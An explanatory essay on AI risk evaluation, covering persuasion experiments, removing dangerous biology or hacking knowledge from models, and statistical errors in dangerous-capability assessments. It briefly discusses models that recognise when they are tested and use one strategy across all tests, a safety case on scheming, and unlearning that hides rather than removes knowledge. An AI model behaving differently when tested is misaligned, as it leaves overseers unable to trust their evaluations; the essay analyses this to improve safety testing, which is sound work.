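*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) changed one capability at a time in a study of 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final rating between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

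In each conversation, the model received one of eight randomly chosen prompts. The basic prompt instructed it only to be as persuasive as it could. Others instructed it to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, listen to their views before arguing, or provide facts and evidence. The facts prompt worked best, moving people by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Moral appeals and listening first did worse than the basic prompt.

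People were randomly assigned to prompts, so those who got the facts prompt were, on average, like those who got the others. The same models also used all eight prompts, so differences in capability can't explain why one prompt worked better than another, and the prompts must have changed what the models did.

Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the number of facts affected persuasion. They had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations, a measure they call information density, and it found 466,769. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts had a correlation of 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Prompts that produced more claims also persuaded more people, with a correlation of 0.76, and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion.

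Comparing individual conversations would have been misleading. A curious participant might ask more questions, receive more facts and also be easier to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore used two stages:

1. A machine-learning model predicted the average number of claims for each combination of experimental settings, such as the chatbot, the prompt and any extra training.
2. A regression used that prediction, instead of the actual number of claims, to predict participants' final attitudes.

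The prediction depends only on settings that the researchers assigned, so a participant's curiosity can't affect it.

They then measured how much of the settings' effect the number of claims could explain. Suppose people's initial attitudes explain 60% of the variation in their final attitudes. If adding the predicted number of claims raises this to 60.44%, and adding the best prediction that the settings allow raises it to 61%, then claims account for 44% of what the settings can explain. The actual share was 44% across all conditions and 75% for models with their developers' own post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training). Both figures are shares of the variation that the settings can explain, not of all the variation in people's opinions.

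### Model size and post-training

The study also provides evidence on whether general capability explains persuasion. Ten times as much computing power was associated with an extra 1.83 points of persuasion among models that received identical conversational training, but only 0.32 points (95% interval from −1.18 to 1.85) among models that developers had post-trained in their own ways.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), although both of those models are probably much larger. In a direct comparison, it also moved people 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Those two versions are probably the same size, so the difference most likely comes from post-training.

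Neither result identifies a specific capability. Larger models are better at nearly everything, so changing a model's size fails the second condition. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o probably changed many things too, and outsiders don't know what they were.

A cleaner test used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues trained to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. With Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, this raised the persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, at least as high as that of the August 2024 GPT-4o. The small model's own abilities didn't change, so they can't explain the improvement, although a much more capable model chose its replies.

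### Was it the number of claims?

The experiment shows that the facts prompt made models more persuasive. It is weaker evidence that they were more persuasive because they made more claims, since the researchers randomised the prompts, not the number of claims. A request for facts might also make replies longer, better organised or more confident, any of which could make them more persuasive.

The facts prompt also reduced accuracy, with 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims accurate, compared with 78% for other prompts. If people find invented facts more convincing than real ones, this could explain some of the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling a large Llama model to make information up. The model did not become significantly more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak. A comparison across all conditions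 is better evidence. In it, inaccurate claims added nothing to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims.

If the number of claims were the only route and each claim counted equally, the prompts' effects would lie on a straight line, apart from sampling error. The correlation is 0.76 after allowing for that error, which means the number of claims explains 58% of the variance in the prompts' effects. But the correlation's interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the true share could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 98%.

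The reward model's effect is harder to explain by the number of claims alone. The reward model added 2.32 points of persuasion to the open-source models but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, those claims would account for 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. An extra claim may add more persuasion in a conversation with few claims, but it would have to add nearly seven times as much to explain the whole gain. The reward model was probably selecting replies for some other quality as well.

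### Slowing the AI down

A newer set of experiments changed the amount of information more directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI compete against elite debaters, including world champions, and then coached 43 of the debaters using the AI that had beaten them. In one condition, they limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed.

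| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before reply | Claims per conversation | Persuasion compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | about 37 | – |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | about 12 | −4.2 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | about 4.6 | −4.1 points |

(The debaters' 4.6 claims follow from the reported effect of coaching, which added 1.6 claims, or 54%.)

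The restriction eliminated the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. This is strong evidence that the advantage depended on writing more and faster, because the restriction was part of a randomised experiment and the AI models had the same knowledge either way.

The experiment changed message length and speed along with the number of claims, so it doesn't isolate the effect of that number. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how understood they felt fell by only about half as much. Long messages that arrive instantly may also leave people less time to think of objections.

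The debaters' results count against the view that claims alone matter. Reducing the AI's claims from 37 to 12, a factor of about 3, came with a loss of 4.2 points. The coached debaters made fewer claims than the restricted AI, by a further factor of 2.6, but were just as persuasive. Either they had some other advantage that made up for having fewer claims, or much of the AI's loss came from something other than the reduction in claims.

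Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims in a message predicted persuasion better than the number of words did when both were in the same regression. But longer messages usually contain more claims, so collinearity weakens this comparison. They acknowledge that they can't tell why the number of claims predicts persuasion. Each claim might persuade people a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people might take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case.

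An experiment could separate these factors by randomising the number of claims while holding length and speed constant, then varying speed alone. The results might still apply only to opinions, since earlier research found that conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

### Training a model without dangerous biology

A prompt changes how a model uses its knowledge. To find out what the knowledge itself contributes to the risk, researchers can run a *removal experiment*, in which they remove one capability from a model, leave the rest as intact as possible, and measure the risk again.

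O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed biology that could help with weapons by filtering it out of the training data. They trained several models from scratch with the same design, 6.9 billion parameters each, on the same amount of text. The filter worked in up to two stages:

1. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of words common in papers on dangerous biology. This caught 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase.
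2. A small language model read the flagged documents and decided which ones to remove.

The "strong" filter skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document. The "weak" filter used the second stage in the final phase, where it removed 5.0% of documents.

O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Ren and colleagues had found to track general capability closely. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version that didn't display the options together.

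On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but still showed some knowledge, or some skill at guessing. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. A developer can therefore reduce a model's dangerous knowledge without much reducing its general capability, however strongly the two correlate across ordinary models.

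*Unlearning* methods are meant to remove knowledge after training. One such method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text and is meant to preserve that activity for harmless text. It lowered multiple-choice scores more than filtering did. But when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, the circuit-broken ones quickly recovered their dangerous knowledge, which suggests that circuit breaking had mostly hidden it. The filtered models did not recover it, and they still resisted recovery after 10,000 steps of training on text about dangerous biology, so filtering seems to have kept the knowledge out.

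These were small models that could answer single questions but not hold a conversation or carry out a task. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remained. The experiment shows that developers can remove a kind of knowledge, but it didn't measure how much less help an attacker would get as a result. To measure that, researchers would have to give the filtered model to one randomly chosen group of people and the unfiltered model to another, then compare what each group achieved, as in the laboratory trial that CSIS described.

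### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Removing material from the training data of a much more capable model had a smaller effect. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it planned to let anyone download. Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). It also tested a version trained with that material left in.

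| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (rival open model) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

In Moonshot's own test, a model received the source code of software such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The model had three attempts to make the program run code of its choice.

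Without the removal, the new model gained 57 percentage points over K3. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. An obvious interpretation is that most of the gain came from general skills, such as programming and sticking to a long plan. Moonshot AI kept general coding tasks in the training, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports gains in every domain. The security company Irregular compared K3 with the best closed models in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026). K3 seemed to lag less in security knowledge than in working reliably over long tasks, a weakness that more general training could plausibly have fixed.

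The comparison can't prove this. K3.1 Pro is K3 with a lot of additional training, and Maier describes removals only from the later stages, so K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had learned about security in its initial training. The filter may also have missed relevant material, because ordinary code is full of bug reports and security fixes. The 81% could therefore reflect a good deal of specialised knowledge.

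The effect of the removal is uncertain. All four scores in the table fit a test with 21 tasks, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved. A multiple of 21 would fit too, but if there were only 21 tasks, the model with the capability removed solved two fewer than the comparison model. Two equally good models could easily differ by that much. Separate training runs also vary by chance, and The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* describes the comparison model only as "a similar version", so the two models may differ in other ways.

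We also can't use K3's score to estimate how a model with general skill but no security knowledge would perform, because K3 had less training of every kind. Its weakness does seem real, since NIST, the US standards agency, gave it 32% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit flaws in Chrome.

A better experiment would control for the effect of removing any training data at all. Moonshot could train one version without security data and another without an equal amount of unrelated programming data, repeat each run a few times, and test every resulting model on both hacking and ordinary programming. If both removals lowered the hacking score equally, the drop would have little to do with the security data in particular.

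### When removal experiments mislead

A filter can remove more than its target. In the final phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues' small language model let through almost half of the documents that the word list had flagged. The strong filter deleted those too, so models trained on its output missed a lot of text that was probably harmless biology. If those models were less useful to an attacker, the loss of ordinary biology might be part of the reason. Good scores on history or common sense wouldn't rule that out, so researchers need to test the skills closest to the one they removed. O'Brien and colleagues included tests of high-school and college biology for this purpose.

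Unlearning can damage more than the capability it targets. One group of researchers decided against a well-known method partly because earlier tests had found that it made models less fluent and harmed unrelated abilities. If a model has trouble writing sentences, almost any risk it poses would be lower.

Another skill or an outside tool can also make up for what the model has lost. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the relevant summary was in the prompt, so a filtered model with a search engine might be nearly as helpful as one that knew the facts. An attacker could also use the search engine directly, which limits how much the model adds. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the summaries, but no defence held up when the researchers combined the summaries with extra training on dangerous text.

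Researchers who tested only models with search might wrongly conclude that the removed knowledge was unimportant, because the models could look it up. They might make the same mistake with a model that loses only one of its two ways into a network, because it could still use the other.

The test score can also fall while the risk stays the same. After circuit breaking, anyone who can download the model can recover the hidden knowledge by training it further. An attacker can also make more attempts. Suppose every task on Moonshot's test were equally hard and each attempt were independent. Solving 81% of tasks within three attempts would mean a 43% chance per attempt, so five attempts would solve 94%, more than the 90.5% that the unfiltered version solved in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so an attacker would probably need more than five attempts, but extra computing time could make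 up for at least part of the removal. *Closing in on Mythos 5*, by Colville, put the released model only a few points below Claude Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark.

Scores can also overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on false information about dangerous biology, and the models' scores often rose when they should have fallen or stayed the same, possibly because the biological vocabulary helped the models guess.

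Removing knowledge may also do little to reduce a risk that depends on propensity. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data without toxic or harmful text were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful behaviour, and earlier studies had found such models easier to trick in some ways. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that to help with a virus, a model needs precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, but it can be abusive or agree to a harmful request without any specific knowledge.

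## Misplaced credit and blame in dangerous-capability decisions

Few developers have a removal experiment to consult when they decide whether to release a model or which requests to block. They mostly have test scores. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three ways in which companies use such evidence to rule danger in or out:

- A *relative capability assessment* compares a new model with an older one. If the new model scores lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer already considers safe, the developer can treat it as safe too.
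- A *bottleneck assessment* tests for a skill that experts think attackers lack. If novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, a model that can't supply those skills leaves the obstacle in place.
- A *threat simulation assessment* has people or models attempt a large part of an attack. A developer might compare novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet.

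Threat simulations give the most direct evidence but require the most resources. For weaker models, a relative assessment is usually enough. The Frontier Model Forum prefers benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader capabilities for these assessments, because developers can then draw conclusions about dangerous skills without testing each one.

This inference is more reliable when the correlation is higher. Suppose benchmark scores and a dangerous skill are both normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, and a new model scores one standard deviation below an older one. The new model still has a 17% chance of having more of the dangerous skill. With a correlation of 0.95, the chance is 2%.

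European regulators use similar reasoning. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI relaxes some duties for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". Their developers need not publish summaries of their safety work, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that they can skip independent external evaluation, and that the comparison rests partly on benchmark performance. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If it shows that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little left to do for them. That seems reasonable for three sizes of one model, but if such a comparison is wrong, outsiders may never examine the model.

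### Counting one result six times

Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, then runs six tests, all of which are positive. Each test is three times as likely to be positive for a dangerous model as for a safe one (say, 60% compared with 20%).

A 5% chance that the model is dangerous is the same as odds of 1 to 19. Each independent positive result multiplies the odds by 3, so six of them multiply the odds by 3⁶, or 729. The odds become 729 to 19, which is a 97% chance. If the six tests are copies of one test, only the first result counts, so the odds become 3 to 19, which is a 14% chance.

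Real tests usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose all six tests measure only general capability, each with its own random errors, and high general capability is five times as common among dangerous models as among safe ones. Even knowing a model's general capability exactly could then multiply the odds that it is dangerous by at most 5, so no number of these tests can raise the odds by more than that.

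| How the six tests are related | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Independent | 97% |
| All measure only general capability | 21% |
| Copies of one test | 14% |

"Independent" here means that among safe models, a positive result on one test does not make a positive result on another more likely, and that the same is true among dangerous models. The tests would still correlate slightly across all models, because dangerous models tend to get more positive results. But if 5% of models are dangerous, that correlation would be only 0.04. When tests have correlations of 0.7 or 0.8, as capability benchmarks often do, most of the correlation must come from factors other than whether the models are dangerous.

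Double counting can also make a model look too safe. With the same six tests, a negative result is half as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one (40% compared with 80%). Six independent negative results would lower the chance that the model is dangerous from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 1,200, but six copies of one negative result would lower it to only 1 in 39.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies a similar limit to models that recognise when they are being tested. If such a model uses one strategy for all the tests, the results can reveal no more about its safety than that strategy does, however many tests the developer adds.

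Variety in the tests doesn't guarantee independence either. Safety engineers call safety arguments that rest on several kinds of evidence "multi-legged arguments", and *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) cites research on why even diverse evidence may not provide independent support. Tests with different names can also measure much the same thing. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models use software tools correctly, has 20 categories, but Sha and Zhao found only seven distinct groups among them. The 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro had an effective dimensionality of 1.1. A developer who listed high scores in biology and chemistry as two warning signs would therefore be counting nearly the same evidence twice.

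### Safeguarding against a proxy

A developer who restricts what a score measures only because the score predicts a risk may not reduce that risk, since the score and the risk may both depend on something else. For example, shoe size predicts whether a child can open a pill bottle because feet and the ability to open bottles both develop with age, but buying the child smaller shoes would not keep the bottle closed.

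Training compute is one proxy for risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that compute is easy to measure but that more of it doesn't always mean more risk. It suggests using compute to select models for closer study, then comparing them with a reference model. This use of compute is sound, but a cap on compute would be a much weaker safeguard against hacking, because developers can also improve a model's skills after its initial training.

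In biology, test scores could lead developers to restrict the wrong kind of help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it and evading detection. Most existing tests cover planning and parts of enhancement, where information is a large part of the problem. Formulation and delivery depend more on hands-on skill and physical obstacles, and researchers have no agreed tests of how much AI helps with them.

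Suppose AI raises the chance of success at planning from 80% to 100% and at formulation from 5% to 20%. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Blocking all help with planning would reduce the chance of a successful attack by 20%, while blocking all help with formulation would reduce it by 75%. But the model would get nearly full marks on planning tests, and there might be no formulation test, so a developer who relied on test scores would restrict help with planning.

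The planning scores would then fall sharply, so the developer might give the safeguard too much credit. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and warned that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. They found that 79% of the benchmarks mainly report the share of tests a model passes or fails, which gives a serious failure the same weight as a trivial one. A developer can check for misplaced credit by measuring the risk itself after adding the safeguard, or at least by using a test that was not used to design the safeguard.

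Misidentifying a bottleneck can also lead a developer to clear a model. Experts see thinking up new biological threats as one bottleneck, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes that a model that fails a test of this skill may still help attackers in ways nobody has tested.

### Dropping a test that later diverges

Evaluators can know that a test is redundant only for the models they have tested. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between MMLU and R-Judge specificity (accuracy on safe records) across their first nine models, but 0.16 across 20 models. An evaluator who stopped at nine might have dropped the specificity score as another measure of general knowledge. Nine models were too few for that decision, because a correlation of 0.85 from nine models has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 0.97.

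Correlations calculated from a small set of leading models are particularly misleading. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a study of 133 benchmarks, found high correlations between benchmarks in different categories based on only five models, all near the frontier. The strongest model overall tended to score highest on both benchmarks. The paper attributes these correlations to the choice of models rather than a meaningful relationship between the benchmarks.

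A correlation that holds across hundreds of models can still break when a developer changes its training methods. Suppose programming scores have always predicted hacking scores, so an evaluator drops the hacking test to save money. If a developer then trains a new model specifically on exploits, and its hacking skill rises while its programming skill stays the same, the remaining tests show no change. A developer who removes cyberattack data, as Moonshot did, creates the opposite problem, because programming scores could then overstate the model's hacking skill.

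Anterola and colleagues see such a divergence within cybersecurity. They cite evidence that Mythos Preview was further ahead in exploiting flaws than in finding them, and they recommend tracking the two skills separately.

### Clearing a model on a saturated test

A test is saturated when leading models score so close to full marks that it can no longer distinguish between them. A developer who uses such a test to compare a new model with an older one may see the same score for both and conclude that the new model is no more dangerous.

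To avoid this, Anterola and colleagues apply three criteria from SaferAI's risk-modelling method. An indicator must be unsaturated, validated by outside researchers, and directly relevant to the risk. The table shows how they rated the main cybersecurity tests in July 2026.

| Test | Best score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | about 93% | Excluded as saturated |
| The Last Ones | 22 of 32 steps on average | Main indicator |
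| BountyBench | 11% or less | Secondary indicator |
| CyberGym, all 1,507 tasks | about 20% | Candidate |
| CyberGym, OpenAI's own version | 81.8% | Excluded, since no outsider can replicate it |

Excluding Cybench was reasonable because, as in the Mythos dispute, real improvements barely show on a test this easy. A gain that would raise a score from 50% to 73% would raise a score of 93% to only 97%. That is a difference of fewer than two of Cybench's 40 tasks, which could easily be due to chance. SaferAI had used Cybench for several factors in its own risk models only seven months earlier, which shows that an indicator can become obsolete quickly.

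A saturated test can still help show that a weak model is not dangerous. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and that 99% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones pass an easy test. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.5%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 5.5%. A low Cybench score is therefore evidence of safety, but a high score is not, even if it is unchanged from an earlier model's.

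An easier way of scoring the same test can also hide a difference. On The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack, Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both completed 22 steps on average. GPT-5.5 finished the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. A relative assessment based on average steps would treat the two models as equal. But the difference in completed attacks is not statistically significant (p = 0.17), and the table may combine an average from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview with completions from a later one.

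One proposal is that developers add safeguards once a model's completion rate is distinguishable from zero. To prevent one lucky attempt from triggering safeguards, it requires the lower end of an exact 95% confidence interval to be above zero. But a single success is always enough to meet this requirement, so it adds nothing. For one success in ten attempts, the lower end is 0.25%. Ten attempts are also too few to rule out the capability, because a model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all ten about 60% of the time.

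Performance on this test also depends on the computing budget. It improved by up to 59% when researchers increased the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), with no sign of levelling off. A model that never finishes at the lower budget might finish at the higher one.

For biology, Anterola and colleagues found no indicator that met all three criteria and covered a whole attack. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, a set of long-form questions on planning stayed saturated, and scores on a virology troubleshooting test rose from about 38% to 42%. In Anthropic's trials with experts, however, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more critical errors. The trials were small, so the decline may be noise, but the three kinds of test support different conclusions about whether the newer model was more dangerous.

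### Keeping or pruning redundant tests

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a theoretical model of how much extra tests help. They put all tests on a single scale of danger and estimate how dangerous an AI system is by the highest level that any test detects. Let r(u) be the rate at which tests detect danger at level u. If a system has passed the danger threshold y* and reached level y, the chance that testing misses this is:

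exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y* to y

In one of their scenarios, testing is sparse at high levels of danger, and the chance of missing the danger is about 41%. If a developer doubles the number of tests at every level and the new tests are independent of the old ones, r doubles and the chance falls to 0.41², or 17%. If the new tests duplicate the old ones, the chance stays at 41%.

Bova and colleagues' model assumes the favourable case, in which new tests at a given level are independent of the old ones. In a footnote, they suggest treating overlapping tests as one composite test. That avoids double counting, but the developer still needs to know how often the composite detects danger. They leave open how measures of different dangers are related, and note that understanding this would help developers judge which tests to add.

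The main argument for pruning is that it saves money. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that keeping two nearly identical questions doubles the cost and adds little information. A developer could spend the savings on a threat simulation, which would probably be more informative than another thousand knowledge questions.

Redundant tests distort averages, much as duplicate benchmarks distort Shapley values. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) gives the example of a set of 12 benchmarks in which two test pointing and one tests spatial reasoning about video, so a plain average gives pointing twice the weight of spatial reasoning about video. Developers can keep every test and fix this by giving each ability the same total weight.

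Shortening a benchmark also has a different goal from testing for danger. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) surveys methods meant to reproduce the full benchmark's score, ranking or choice of model with less testing. A shortened test could do all of this and still omit the few questions on which an unusually dangerous model would stand out.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) acknowledges that redundant tests can be desirable because they reduce the variance of results. Redundancy can also prevent misplaced credit. In the earlier example of noisy controls, a benchmark that measured only general capability had a false partial correlation of 0.34 with the risk because the control had a reliability of 0.8. If the researchers instead controlled for the average of six such benchmarks, the control's reliability would be 0.96 and the false correlation would fall to 0.10.

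A second test also makes cheating harder. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists 57 ways benchmarks can mislead decision-makers. One is that developers can run a benchmark as many times as they like, which lets them tune a model to it. If an outside evaluator has a private test of the same skill, tuning should raise the model's score on the public test but leave its score on the private one about the same.

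Redundant tests are also useful for detecting that something has changed. When two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.96, as BBH and MMLU-Pro do, a model's standardised scores on them should differ by at least one standard deviation in only about 1 model in 2,500. At 0.73, the typical correlation between two benchmarks, the figure is about 1 in 6. Such a gap between two nearly redundant tests is therefore a strong reason to investigate how the developer trained the model.

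Pruning makes most sense for near-identical questions and tests of general capability. Dangerous-capability and safety tests are riskier to drop, partly because other tests often predict them less well. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, the most predictable benchmark had a correlation of 0.997 with its best predictor. The lowest such correlation was 0.62, for a set of safety tests. Wang and colleagues found a median correlation of only 0.22 between their agent-safety benchmarks. If a dangerous-capability test is redundant but cheap to run, the developer can keep it and count it and its near-duplicates as one piece of evidence.

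### What a report should state

Readers of a safety report could spot most of these errors if it included four things:

- **The models used.** The report should name them and identify any that share a developer or an earlier version, since a correlation can disappear when the set changes.
- **The correlations.** Readers need the correlations between tests, with confidence intervals, to judge how many independent results there are.
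- **Unique and shared contributions.** These show how much of the explained risk the analyst could credit to one test alone.
- **The sense of attribution.** A claim that a score predicts a risk requires different evidence from a claim that changing the capability would reduce it.

In the example with 20 models, the report could state that programming and security scores had a correlation of 0.9 and that about 85% of what they explained together was shared. It could then claim that the two scores predict break-ins, but it would have no basis for recommending which skill to remove.

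The evidence that a developer needs depends on the decision:

| Decision | What the developer needs to show |
|---|---|
| Choose models for closer testing | The score predicts the risk in models outside the original sample |
| Clear a model by comparing it with an older one | The score still predicts the risk for models trained in the new way, and the test isn't saturated |
| Remove a capability | The risk falls when the capability is gone and other skills are intact |
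| Block certain requests | Attackers achieve less with the safeguard on |

The report should also state what the tests leave out. Yu and colleagues found an explicit statement of limitations, such as the possibility that models had seen the test questions during training, for only 34% of the benchmarks they reviewed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined an argument that relied on models doing badly in tests of stealth and situational awareness. It asked whether the tests represented the capability, whether the models really did badly, and whether this meant that they would be incapable in actual use. For situational awareness, it found moderate support for the narrow claim that current models do not reliably show the specific behaviours in the tests.

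Developers could also report how much a result should change someone's mind, which Kaur calculates for tests with no harmful answers. Suppose a risky model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to 1 in 2,000. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the chance that it is risky falls from 5% to 3.9%. If the rates are instead 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result lowers the chance from 5% to 0.4%.

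Sometimes the decision depends on an attribution. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and it must be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling. Anterola and colleagues estimate that between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's models improved 2.7 times as fast as their earlier trend. If that pace continued, whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold would depend on the cause of the speedup, which Anthropic attributes to its human researchers.

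Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold of five times the earlier rate of progress for at least three months, whatever the cause, because faster progress increases other risks too. Outsiders could check from published scores whether the threshold had been met. But they wouldn't know whether AI had caused the acceleration, which matters for predicting whether progress will speed up further.
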